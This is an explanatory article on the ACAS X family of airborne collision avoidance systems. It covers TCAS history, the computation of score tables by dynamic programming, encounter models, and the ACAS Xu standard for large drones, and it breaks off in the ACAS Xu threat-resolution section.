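# ACAS X collision avoidance for drones and the attempt to compress it into neural networks

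## Mid-air collision avoidance from TCAS to ACAS X

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) is a family of aircraft systems that detect an impending mid-air collision and select a manoeuvre to prevent it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsors it as the successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which large passenger and cargo aircraft carry today. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, whereas ACAS X looks up its decisions in large tables computed in advance. Two members of the family are for drones. In 2016 researchers proposed replacing the table for large drones with neural networks about a thousand times smaller. Those prototypes became the best-known test case in the formal verification of neural networks, which attempts to prove mathematically how a network will behave.

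Collision avoidance is the last of several layers that keep aircraft apart. Air traffic controllers act first, watching ground radar and assigning routes and altitudes so that, for example, two aircraft on instrument flight plans pass 1,000 feet apart vertically. As aircraft get closer, pilots have a duty to stay "well clear" of other traffic, which means far enough away that neither aircraft has to manoeuvre abruptly. In crewed aircraft, they do this largely by looking out of the window. A collision avoidance system is for cases where both layers have failed. TCAS typically gives its first warning about 40 seconds before a possible collision and its instruction to manoeuvre about 25 seconds before. It relies on equipment on the aircraft rather than on the ground, and pilots should follow its instruction if it conflicts with the controller's.

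A drone has no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft, so equipment has to handle both self-separation, which keeps the drone well clear of them, and collision avoidance. The FAA's *Integration of ACAS-X into Sense and Avoid for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), which summarizes a research project, divides the task this way. One aim of the project was to determine when a drone should switch from self-separation to collision avoidance.

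### An encounter, second by second

Suppose a drone flies north at 200 knots while a light aeroplane flies south towards it at 100 knots, 50 feet higher and on a track 200 feet to the west. The drone carries the collision avoidance system, which makes it the *ownship*. The aeroplane is the *intruder*. They close at 300 knots, so when they are five nautical miles apart, they are one minute from passing each other.

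The system on the drone updates its output every second. At first the output is *clear of conflict* (COC), meaning that no avoidance manoeuvre is needed. Perhaps half a minute before the aircraft would pass, it changes to an *advisory*, a manoeuvre for the ownship to make, in this case "turn right at 3 degrees per second". After ten seconds of turning, the drone's heading has changed by 30 degrees and it is some 860 feet east of its old track. The aeroplane passes at a distance, and the output returns to COC.

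Without the turn, the two aircraft would have passed 200 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically. That would have been a *near mid-air collision* (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Most NMACs are not collisions, but engineers count them because real collisions are too rare to give usable statistics and because it is largely luck whether two aircraft that close actually touch. COC can also be dangerous, since a system that gave it throughout this encounter would have let the NMAC happen.

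### TCAS II and its rules

Accidents drove the development of TCAS. A collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 killed 128 people and led to the creation of the FAA. Two more collisions involving airliners, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, convinced Congress that aircraft needed an onboard protective system, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012). Congress mandated one in 1987. The risk of mid-air collision has since fallen by 90 per cent, partly because of TCAS, according to an FAA presentation cited by the aviation news outlet The Air Current.

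TCAS II, the version that gives pilots avoidance instructions, finds other aircraft by radio. Once a second it transmits an interrogation, and nearby aircraft reply through their transponders, the radio units that also answer air traffic control radar. TCAS II calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay of the reply, uses its antenna to estimate the bearing roughly, and reads the altitude from the reply.

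The logic then extends both flight paths in straight lines and computes the time to closest approach and the distance by which the aircraft would miss. If both are small, it alerts the pilots. A "traffic advisory" prompts them to look for the intruder and get ready. A "resolution advisory", which is an advisory in the sense defined above, instructs them to climb, descend, level off or hold a vertical rate. The logic simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a 5-second delay for the pilot to react followed by an acceleration of 0.25 g, and picks the direction that leaves more separation. It then selects the gentlest vertical rate that still gives the required distance. When the intruder also has TCAS, the two units exchange messages to avoid sending both aircraft the same way.

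The full logic is more complicated than that outline. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a large body of heuristic rules and parameter settings, many of which compensate for noisy sensors and for pilots who react early, late or weakly. Other rules decide when to strengthen or reverse an advisory and how to handle several intruders at once. In *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (2013), Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson call the logic "difficult to modify" and say it does not easily support new sources of surveillance data. James Kuchar of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to develop TCAS, described the system as "extremely successful but also very rigid" in the laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025).

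The collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002 illustrates the danger of that rigidity. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed a controller's instructions and descended instead, while the second obeyed TCAS and also descended. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow a reversal in that situation. The standard for a corrected version, 7.1, appeared in 2008. According to FlightGlobal's history of the European rules, Europe did not make that version mandatory until 2015, thirteen years after the collision.

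Unneeded alerts are a more common problem. In more than four years of US monitoring data, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that 51 per cent of resolution advisories arose between aircraft flying in visual conditions with 500 feet of vertical separation, which is normal and safe. TCAS has difficulty distinguishing these cases from real threats because it extrapolates flight paths in straight lines and has no information about what the pilots intend. Pilots comply with only 65 per cent of climb advisories and 70 per cent of descend advisories, according to FAA figures reported by The Air Current. Nobody has established exactly why, but studies suggest that pilots respond more readily when a system gives fewer false alarms.

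### Why TCAS II suits drones poorly

TCAS II needs an aircraft that has room and electrical power for its interrogating radio and can reach the vertical rates in its advisories. An ordinary climb advisory calls for 1,500 feet per minute and a strengthened one for 2,500, which is beyond many drones and most helicopters. An aircraft that climbs poorly might avoid a collision by turning, but TCAS II has no turn advisories because its antenna measures bearing too crudely to support them. TCAS III, an attempt to add them, had failed by 1995.

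Sensing is an equally large obstacle. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. An airliner's crew may still see such an aircraft, but a drone needs radar, infrared sensors or cameras to detect it, and the TCAS logic cannot use their data. The assumed 5-second reaction time also suits drones poorly, because a remote pilot receives the advisory over a radio link and an autopilot might carry it out immediately.

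Standards for drones nevertheless began by borrowing from TCAS. In 2017 the FAA noted that RTCA, the body that writes US avionics standards, had set the same interrogation requirements for drones as for TCAS, although the TCAS requirements were written with large transport aircraft in mind. The agency wanted the antenna requirements re-examined to account for drones' size, weight and power limits.

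### The ACAS X family

MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the new approach, and the FAA formed a team of organisations to bring it to maturity. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is another main developer.

ACAS X differs from TCAS mainly in using a table of numbers instead of rules. The designers specify a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, a penalty for an NMAC and a much smaller penalty for an alert, then use dynamic programming to compute the table. To revise the system, they adjust the model or the penalties and generate a new table, which manufacturers can load without changing any code. The logic can also take position data from any source that performs well enough, such as ADS-B, the satellite-derived position report that aircraft in most US airspace must broadcast. Other sources, such as radar and electro-optical sensors, matter most to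 drones.

With different tables and sensors, the same method can serve very different aircraft:

- ACAS Xa is the version for large commercial aircraft and the direct replacement for TCAS II.
- ACAS Xo adds modes that prevent unwanted alerts in particular operations, such as approaches to parallel runways, according to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, a change to the standards of the UN's civil aviation agency.
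- ACAS Xu is the version for large uncrewed aircraft and can advise turns as well as climbs and descents.
- ACAS sXu is the version for small drones.
- ACAS Xr is the version for helicopters and other rotorcraft; it can combine vertical and horizontal guidance, and in one mode it treats the ground as an intruder.

Regulators have accepted ACAS Xa, but manufacturers have been slow to follow. The FAA's approval standard took effect on 28 February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), a presentation for the FAA, reported that the agency had granted no certifications for ACAS Xa and received no applications. The European Union (2025) opened its airspace to the system. Aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats may now meet the EU's requirement to carry a collision avoidance system with either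 ACAS Xa or TCAS II version 7.1; the requirement does not extend to drones. In March 2026 The Air Current still found no commercial version with FAA certification. If the outlet's performance figures are right, the delay is keeping aircraft from a system that would cut nuisance alerts by 65 per cent and the risk of collision by 20 per cent.

Pressure to adopt ACAS X has grown since 29 January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, D.C., killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS gave a traffic advisory about 19 seconds before impact but no resolution advisory, because TCAS suppresses these below 1,000 feet and the aircraft were at about 300 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, calculated that ACAS X aboard the helicopter would have alerted its crew 73 seconds before impact. It recommended that the FAA make ACAS X mandatory.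 However, ACAS Xa has the same altitude cut-off as TCAS, so installing it on the airliner would not have produced a resolution advisory.

Congress has focused on mandating ADS-B In, the equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts, which ACAS X needs for certification. In November 2026, senators announced a deal on the civilian part of the mandate, but the military provisions remained unsettled (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). Three days later, *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says* (Daleo, 2026) quoted the chair of the Senate's aviation subcommittee as being ready for the bill to slip into 2027.

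The neural networks in the verification literature are research prototypes for ACAS Xu, but some accounts confuse them with the approved system. In the 2026 commentary *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, Bianco writes that ACAS X has flown on commercial aircraft for years and that neural networks compress its tables on board. The certification record contradicts the claim about commercial flights. Loosely calling the whole family "machine learning" adds to the confusion, since dynamic programming computes the tables from an explicit model and does not train a network on examples.

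### Lookup tables and ReLU networks

A lookup table stores answers worked out in advance. In a much simplified table for ACAS X, the rows might stand for the intruder's relative altitude and the columns for the seconds left before a possible collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues give an example from such a table in which the ownship is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, 200 feet below an intruder in level flight and 20 seconds from a possible collision. The best action is to descend. The actual ACAS X table is a *score table*, which holds a score for every possible advisory in every state, and the system picks the advisory with the best score. Since position and speed vary continuously, the designers divide each variable into steps, and the number of entries multiplies with every variable they add. Ten steps in each of five variables make 100,000 states, and two more variables bring the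 total to 10 million. An early ACAS X table for vertical advisories took up about 300 megabytes.

A neural network computes its answer from a formula each time. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network consists of layers of simple units. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For instance, a unit that computes max(0, 2*x* − 3) outputs 0 when *x* is 1 and 1 when *x* is 2. A whole hidden layer computes **h** = max(0, *W***x** + **b**), where **x** is the list of inputs, *W* the weights and **b** the constants. The result feeds the next layer, and the last layer gives one score per advisory without the cut-off at zero. The scores change linearly with the inputs as long as the same units stay above zero, and their slope changes where a unit switches on or off.

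Engineers train the network to imitate a score table by adjusting its weights step by step until its scores come close to the stored ones. They then need to keep only the weights and constants, which can take up far less memory than the table. Because the match is approximate, a small error can reverse the order of two advisories that have nearly equal scores in the table, and the network then gives a different advisory than the table would.

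## How the ACAS X score tables are computed

MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the method behind the score tables around 2010. In *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed generating avoidance logic for drones automatically from models of the aircraft, the sensors and the intruder, so that engineers would not have to write a new algorithm for every combination of sensor and airframe. In *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) developed the approach into a possible replacement for the TCAS logic. Their prototype advises only climbs and descents. The later ACAS X tables use different variables and penalties but the same principle.

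### The model of an encounter

The designers first model an encounter as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the probability of each possible next state is known and depends only on the current state and the action chosen. The state therefore has to contain everything relevant to what happens next.

In the simplest prototype, the aircraft approach head-on and neither turns. Five variables describe the state: the height of the intruder relative to the ownship, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time until they meet horizontally, and the advisory state, which records the active advisory and how many seconds remain before the pilot acts on it. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos divided relative height into 21 values 100 feet apart, each vertical rate into 21 values, and time into 41 values one second apart. With 23 possible advisory states, that makes about 8.7 million states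 (21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23).

The actions are clear of conflict (COC) and a small set of advisories that use the same vertical rates as TCAS. In an encounter, the system first advises the pilot to climb or descend, and it can later strengthen, reverse or withdraw that advisory. In this version of the model, the pilot responds exactly 5 seconds after a first advisory and 3 seconds after a changed one.

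When a pilot is not following an advisory, the model gives the aircraft a random vertical acceleration every second, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. Both aircraft therefore wander up and down around a straight course. TCAS instead projects one straight path for each aircraft. Some other algorithms search for any manoeuvre that would end in an NMAC, which can lead to far too many alerts. The MDP covers the whole range of paths and weights each by its probability.

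Finally, the designers assign penalties, which in the prototype are 1 for an NMAC, 0.01 for an alert, 0.01 for a reversal and 0.009 for a strengthening. They also assign a reward of 0.0001 for every second of COC, which favours ending an advisory once the danger has passed. With these values, an alert is worthwhile roughly when it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point.

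### Working backwards from the closest approach

The score of an action is its expected cost: the average total of all penalties from now until the end of the encounter, provided that the system makes the best choice at every later step. The lowest score is therefore the best. Dynamic programming computes the scores with the *Bellman equation*:

*J*ₖ(*s*) = minₐ [ *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σₛ′ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *J*ₖ₋₁(*s′*) ]

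Here *k* is the number of seconds left before the closest approach, *C*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of taking action *a* in state *s*, and *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that the next state will be *s′*. *J*ₖ₋₁(*s′*) is the lowest expected cost from *s′* with *k* − 1 seconds left. The expression in square brackets is the score of action *a*, which goes into the table.

The equation derives the costs at one moment from the costs a second later, so the computation starts at the closest approach and works backward. No decisions remain at that point, so the cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. From these values a computer works out the scores for one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on back to 40 seconds. This procedure, called *backward induction*, doesn't require listing every complete flight path. Kochenderfer and colleagues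 note that there are more possible paths than particles in the universe, yet the prototype table took less than a minute to compute on one processor core.

As a small example, let *h* be the height difference between two aircraft in coarse units (0, 1, 2 and so on). If *h* is 0 at time 0, there is an NMAC, which carries a penalty of 1. Without an alert, *h* falls by 1, stays the same or rises by 1 at each step, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, except that from 0 it stays the same or rises by 1 with probability 1/2 each. With an alert, *h* rises by 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise stays the same. Each step of alerting carries a penalty of 0.1.

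At the last step before the closest approach, if *h* is 0, waiting leaves a 1/2 probability of an NMAC, so its expected cost is 0.5. Alerting costs 0.1 and reduces that probability to 1/4, for a total of 0.35. If *h* is 1, waiting costs 0.25, but alerting costs only 0.1 because *h* cannot fall during an alert. If *h* is 2, no NMAC is possible in the remaining step, so waiting costs nothing.

For the step before that, the lowest costs just found (0.35, 0.10 and 0) replace the NMAC penalty. If *h* is 0, waiting leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability and costs ½ × 0.35 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.225. Alerting costs 0.1 + ¼ × 0.35 + ¾ × 0.10 = 0.2625. The same calculation for the other heights completes the table.

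| Steps left | *h* | Cost of waiting | Cost of alerting | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | Alert |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Alert |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | Wait |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.2625 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1375 | 0.125 | Alert |
| 2 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.10 | Wait |

### Why waiting can be the best choice

With two steps left and the aircraft at the same height, the best action is to wait, although this is the most dangerous of the three positions. The probability of an NMAC is 12.5 per cent if the system waits once and then alerts, and 6.25 per cent if it alerts at both steps. The extra alert carries a penalty of 0.1, which outweighs the 0.0625 reduction in risk. When *h* is 1, an immediate alert is better, because it will probably raise *h* to 2, where no second alert is necessary. Waiting adds little risk in this example only because the system can still alert a step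 later, and backward induction takes that into account.

The prototype table contains a similar pattern. When both aircraft are level, at nearly the same height and still well apart, its best output is COC, but if the intruder were somewhat higher or lower, the best output would be an advisory. On a plot of the best actions, this appears as a notch in the area where the system alerts. The main reason is that the system has to choose between a climb and a descent, a choice the small example leaves out. After a few more seconds it may be clear whether the intruder will pass above or below, so waiting can prevent a wrong advisory that the system would later have to reverse. TCAS does not delay its alerts in this way, and Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

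The prototype also gives no first advisory in the last 5 seconds before the closest approach. The modelled pilot always takes at least 5 seconds to react, so an alert would be penalized without changing the outcome. Some real pilots would react sooner, so Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also tried models in which the pilot starts to respond with probability 1/6 in each second after a first advisory. Late alerts are worthwhile when the model allows quick responses. The model used to compute the later ACAS X tables covers a wide range of response delays.

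### Reading the table in flight

The state of an encounter rarely falls exactly on a grid point. An intruder 130 feet above the ownship, for instance, lies between the stored heights of 100 and 200 feet. The software averages each action's scores at those two points, with a weight of 0.7 for 100 feet and 0.3 for 200 feet, and then picks the action with the lowest result. It averages scores rather than the best actions because there is no meaningful midpoint between "climb" and "descend". With four continuous variables, it has to combine the scores at 16 surrounding points.

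In the small example, suppose one step remains and *h* is 1.5. The interpolated score is 0.125 for waiting and 0.10 for alerting, so the system picks the lower score and alerts. When *h* is 1.8, the score for waiting is only 0.05, so the system waits.

Designers need a similar technique to build the table, because a random acceleration usually puts an aircraft in a state between grid points. The program divides the probability of that state among the neighbouring grid points, giving the largest share to the nearest.

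The time to the closest approach is harder to handle because real aircraft turn and change speed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos therefore computed two tables. One holds the scores for vertical motion at each possible number of seconds before the closest approach. The other comes from a random model of horizontal motion and gives the probability that the intruder will first be within 500 feet horizontally after each number of seconds from 0 to 39. The remaining probability is that the intruder does not come that close within the period. In flight, the software multiplies the vertical score for each time by the probability of that time and adds the products.

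In one simulated encounter, the software estimated a probability of about 40 per cent that the intruder would stay at least 500 feet away horizontally for the next 39 seconds. The system advised a descent because its combined score was narrowly the lowest, at 0.00928, compared with 0.00972 for COC and 0.0113 for a climb.

Splitting the problem reduced the storage from more than a terabyte to 500 megabytes. The method assumes that advisories do not affect horizontal motion. That holds for climbs and descents but not for turns, so a system that advises turns needs a different set-up. Even for vertical advisories, the prototype needed a correction for aircraft on nearly parallel courses, which may stay within 500 feet of each other horizontally for many seconds. The original calculation ended as soon as they came that close, so the designers added five further steps at time zero so that the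 system could still issue useful advisories.

### Uncertain measurements

The calculation so far treats the intruder's position as known. The prototype's sensor model, based on TCAS equipment, has a typical bearing error of 10 degrees. At a distance of three nautical miles, that error misplaces the intruder by about half a nautical mile to one side. The software therefore uses a probability distribution over possible states instead of a single position.

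A *Kalman filter* updates this distribution every second. It predicts the next position and velocity from a model of the motion, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. The standard version works only with linear equations, and converting distance and bearing to position is not linear. An *unscented* Kalman filter instead chooses a few sample points that represent the centre and spread of the distribution, puts them through the exact equations and calculates a new centre and spread from the results.

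The prototype uses an unscented filter for horizontal motion and draws 13 weighted samples from its estimate. Altitude reports are fairly accurate, so a standard filter provides a single best estimate of the intruder's altitude and vertical rate. The software also uses the ownship's vertical rate to estimate the probability that the pilot is following the current advisory.

The system then finds the score of every available action in each sampled state, multiplies it by the sample's weight and adds up the results for each action. If *b*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, the system picks the action *a* with the smallest Σ *b*(*s*) *J*(*s*, *a*). In the small example, suppose one step remains and the filter gives a 55 per cent probability that *h* is 2 and a 45 per cent probability that it is 1. Waiting then has a weighted score of 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125, while alerting has a score of 0.10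 in either state. The system therefore alerts, although waiting is the best action in the more likely state.

This rule, called QMDP, accounts for current uncertainty about the state but assumes there will be none a second later. It therefore assigns no extra value to actions that would improve later measurements. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected this to matter little because the choice of advisory hardly affects how much information the sensors provide.

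The rule also lets a manufacturer fit a different sensor and change the filter without recomputing the table, because sensor errors enter the calculation only in flight. But if the new sensor is much less accurate, the designers should lower the penalty for an alert to preserve safety, and that requires a new table.

### Online costs

Including some considerations in the table would make it too large. For example, the designers could add height above the ground as another state variable, with a heavy penalty for descending at low altitude, but dividing height into even ten steps would make the table ten times larger. ACAS X handles such considerations with *online costs*, penalties that the software adds to the stored scores during flight. A large enough penalty can rule out a descent close to the ground, or an advisory that conflicts with a coordination message from the intruder's collision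 avoidance system.

The drawback is that the stored scores do not account for these penalties in advance. A score may be low because it was computed as if a descent would be available five seconds later, when the ground will rule it out. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge the same problem in coordination. When a message from the other aircraft forbids certain advisories, their prototype picks the allowed advisory with the lowest score, but that score was computed as if no such restriction would apply later. They did not expect this to impair performance much.

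### Several intruders

A table for two intruders would need at least two more variables, for the second intruder's relative height and vertical rate. According to Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, it would use at least a hundred times as much memory. Instead, they look up the scores for each intruder separately and combine them.

Simply following the advisory for the nearest intruder can go wrong. If the ownship is flying between two intruders and the nearer one is above, the system will advise a descent towards the other. Scores contain more information than a single recommended action, since they also indicate how bad each alternative would be. The result still depends on how the software combines them, as one of the simulated encounters illustrates:

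| Action | Score, first intruder | Score, second intruder | Sum | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descend | 0.00595 | 0.001 | 0.00695 | 0.00595 |
| COC | 0.00601 | 0 | 0.00601 | 0.00601 |
| Climb | 0.00741 | 0.001 | 0.00841 | 0.00741 |

The second intruder was flying away and posed no real threat. Adding the scores still makes COC the best choice, because the sum counts the 0.001 alert penalty twice even though the pilot would receive only one advisory. Taking the larger score for each action makes a descent the best choice. The prototype used this method in the simulation, and the ownship passed safely below one intruder and above the other.

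The method may also send the ownship between two intruders, where it may need to change direction quickly to avoid the second one. Richard Williams of Lincoln Laboratory proposed a compromise that adds up the collision costs for all intruders but counts the cost of the advisory only once. None of these methods plans for the intruders jointly, because each score is computed as if the system will deal with one intruder and ignore the rest for the remainder of the encounter.

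### Encounter models for testing and tuning

The MDP uses a deliberately crude model of random aircraft motion. It ignores air traffic control and the type of airspace, and it makes an aircraft that has just begun to level off no more likely to continue doing so than to climb again. Good results under that model could mean only that the table fits the model's assumptions, so engineers evaluate the table with an *encounter model*, a statistical model built from recorded traffic that generates realistic close encounters for simulation. They cannot easily optimize the table on the encounter model, because each added variable multiplies the number of table entries. The Lincoln Laboratory model for traffic under air traffic control uses 16 variables just to set up an encounter.

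NMACs are too rare for these tests to rely on recorded encounters alone. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008), in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*, describe how the laboratory used data from 130 US radars to build an encounter generator. For controlled traffic, they collected about 1,600 encounters a day continuously from December 2007 to August 2008. The research organisation MITRE developed the first US encounter model in 1984, using 1,683 encounters in total, and that model represented only vertical motion.

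The new models are *Bayesian networks*, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. In the model for uncontrolled traffic, for example, an aircraft's next vertical rate depends on its present vertical rate, its altitude band and the class of airspace. The researchers filled in the probabilities by counting how often each value followed each combination of the values it depends on in the radar tracks.

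The researchers also had to decide which arrows to include. A network with no arrows would need only 16 parameters, but it could not represent important relationships, such as fast turns seldom coinciding with fast climbs. A fully connected network would need more than 7.6 million, too many to estimate from the data. They compared candidate networks using a statistical score that balances fit against complexity and chose one with 9,296 parameters.

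To generate an encounter, a program draws a starting situation from the network and then repeatedly draws new vertical rates, turn rates and changes in speed for both aircraft. The aircraft can manoeuvre several times before they meet, unlike those in earlier encounter models. The simulator runs the encounter with a collision avoidance system on board and records whether an NMAC occurs.

Lincoln Laboratory made separate models for two kinds of encounter. If a controller is in contact with at least one of the aircraft, the controller's instructions may already have affected both flight paths, so the model has to represent the paths together. Aircraft that fly by sight without a controller's help meet more or less at random, so their model generates each path independently. The second kind of encounter is especially important for drones, which have no pilot on board to spot the other aircraft.

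Radar data cover gliders and balloons poorly because most of them carry no transponder. In *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2009) used satellite-navigation tracks to model these and other unconventional aircraft. In *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling*, Weinert, Edwards and colleagues (2020) describe similar work on the flight paths of small drones.

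A realistic simulation needs a model of how pilots respond as well as realistic flight paths. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, point out that the usual response models don't account for the geometry of the encounter or the sequence of alerts. Simulations that use these models may underestimate the risk of collision.

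Before any testing, designers can make a table less dependent on a single motion model. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed a table from three models, with typical random accelerations of 4, 6 and 8 feet per second squared. At each step of the backward induction, they gave every action the highest of its three expected costs. In simulation, this reduced NMACs but increased alerts.

### What people still decide

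Dynamic programming finds the best decisions for a given set of costs, but people have to set the costs. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos write that they chose theirs "somewhat arbitrarily", and in different experiments they set the cost of an alert to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. In the small example, a change on that scale reverses a decision. If the alert cost is 0.05 instead of 0.1, with two steps left and the aircraft at the same height, the total cost is 0.1625 for alerting and 0.175 for waiting. The system should therefore alert at once, although the danger is the same. The decision switches at an alert cost of 0.0625.

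In practice, the designers treat the costs largely as settings to adjust. They can compute tables with a range of alert costs, simulate each one and plot safety against the frequency of alerts. They can then pick the table with the fewest alerts at a required level of safety, or the safest table with a tolerable number of alerts. Someone still has to decide what level of safety to require or how many alerts pilots should tolerate.

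For ACAS X, a team of experts made these decisions over several rounds of simulation. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe six rounds in which the team compared the results with TCAS, agreed on the most important changes and had the logic adjusted. The team paid particular attention to reversals and to advisories that send one aircraft through the other's altitude, because these can confuse pilots or make them distrust the system even if the aircraft pass safely.

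The designers also decide what to leave out of the model. They did not explicitly represent approaches to parallel runways, which bring aircraft close together but carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. The resulting logic gave more advisories than TCAS did during those approaches.

Finally, people have to judge whether the computed behaviour makes sense. They cannot do this by reading millions of numbers, so they look at plots that colour each combination of relative height and time by the best action, with all other variables fixed. The notch and the silent last 5 seconds are easy to see on such a plot, but covering every grid point of even the simplest prototype would take 10,143 plots.

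## ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft

ACAS Xu applies the table-based method to large drones and handles self-separation as well as collision avoidance. According to *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386*, an sUAS News article from the equipment maker Sagetech, the drones likely to need it weigh more than 55 pounds and fly above 400 feet.

### From prototype to joint standard

Collision avoidance equipment must meet *minimum operational performance standards* (MOPS) to gain approval. RTCA's committee SC-147, established in 1980, writes the MOPS for TCAS. Since 2013 the committee has developed ACAS X with WG-75, a working group of RTCA's European counterpart EUROCAE, according to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 147* (2024).

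Another RTCA committee, SC-228, writes DO-365, the standard for *detect-and-avoid* systems, which take the place of a pilot's lookout. DO-365 specifies how well a system must keep a drone clear of other traffic, but leaves the choice of algorithm open. It sorts equipment into classes. Class 1 has no separate collision avoidance function, while Class 2 adds TCAS II to an independent function that keeps the drone well clear of traffic. The lack of a separate function in Class 1 worried some committee members, and the FAA convened a panel to determine when Class 1 or Class 2 would be sufficient, according to RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022). ACAS Xu is Class 3, in which one system does both jobs. Unlike Class 2, it also provides collision avoidance against aircraft without transponders, according to *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation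 of ACAS Xu*.

The logic went through several versions before it became a standard. *An introduction to ACAS Xu and the challenges ahead*, by Manfredi and Jestin, describes an early concept that already included horizontal advisories and automatic responses. Wu (2018), at NASA, compared a later version, Run 3, with DAIDALUS, a reference algorithm for detect and avoid.

SC-147 and WG-75 met on 9 September 2020 to approve the final draft. Reviewers had submitted nearly 900 comments, none of them a formal objection, according to the minutes, RTCA's *Special Committee 147* (2020). The developers were still changing the logic in response to comments. They retuned the online costs for climbs and descents and halved the number of times the system revised a turn advisory.

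RTCA published *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* as DO-386 on 17 December 2020, and EUROCAE published the standard as ED-275 the same month. Volume I contains the requirements and tests, and Volume II describes the algorithm in the programming language Julia. The RTCA edition is 1,935 pages long, according to its catalogue entry.

Unlike DO-365, DO-386 prescribes the algorithm itself. Manufacturers can write their own software, but they have to run it on about 2,600 test encounters and match the expected outputs within set tolerances. ACAS Xu's alert timing differed from DO-365's in seven areas, including cases where radar is the only source of data or the intruder's altitude is unknown. The committees agreed on exemptions and documented them in an appendix to DO-365B, the 2021 revision.

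### From sensors to tracks

ACAS Xu can detect an intruder by interrogating its transponder, as TCAS does, by receiving its ADS-B broadcasts, or by using an air-to-air radar on the drone. Only the radar works against an aircraft that transmits nothing.

ADS-B gives accurate positions, but somebody could broadcast the position of an aircraft that does not exist. ACAS Xu therefore issues an advisory based on ADS-B only if interrogation or radar has confirmed the data, according to EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020).

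The radar has to detect other aircraft far enough away to leave time for a manoeuvre. The FAA's draft order *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025) defines two radar classes with features for ACAS Xu. Class B1 allows 25 seconds between the last radar measurement at the required detection range and the start of the manoeuvre. Class B2, for more manoeuvrable drones with shorter delays, normally allows 10 seconds. If two aircraft close at 300 knots, the extra 15 seconds adds 1.25 nautical miles to the range a Class B1 radar needs.

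All these measurements go to the *surveillance and tracking module*, the first of the two main parts of the algorithm. It estimates each intruder's position and velocity and determines which measurements belong to the same aircraft. If it matches them incorrectly, one intruder may appear as two.

That decision becomes harder at close range. A sideways error of 200 feet changes an intruder's bearing by about 0.6 degrees when it is three nautical miles away, but by 11 degrees when it is 1,000 feet away. During the 2020 review, the developers found that such differences could make the module split a track just as the intruder came close. They corrected this by limiting how far the assumed uncertainty could shrink. Radar tracks could also split when both aircraft were manoeuvring, so the developers made the matching more tolerant of errors.

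### Climbs, turns or both

The *threat resolution module* takes the tracks and chooses the advisory. It has separate logic for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres and applies online costs to the scores. A vertical advisory gives a vertical rate, and a horizontal advisory gives a *target track angle*, the direction over the ground in which the drone should fly. In the encounter with the light aeroplane, the system might direct the northbound drone to turn right to a track of 030 degrees. This specifies where the turn should end, rather than a turn rate such as 3 degrees per second.

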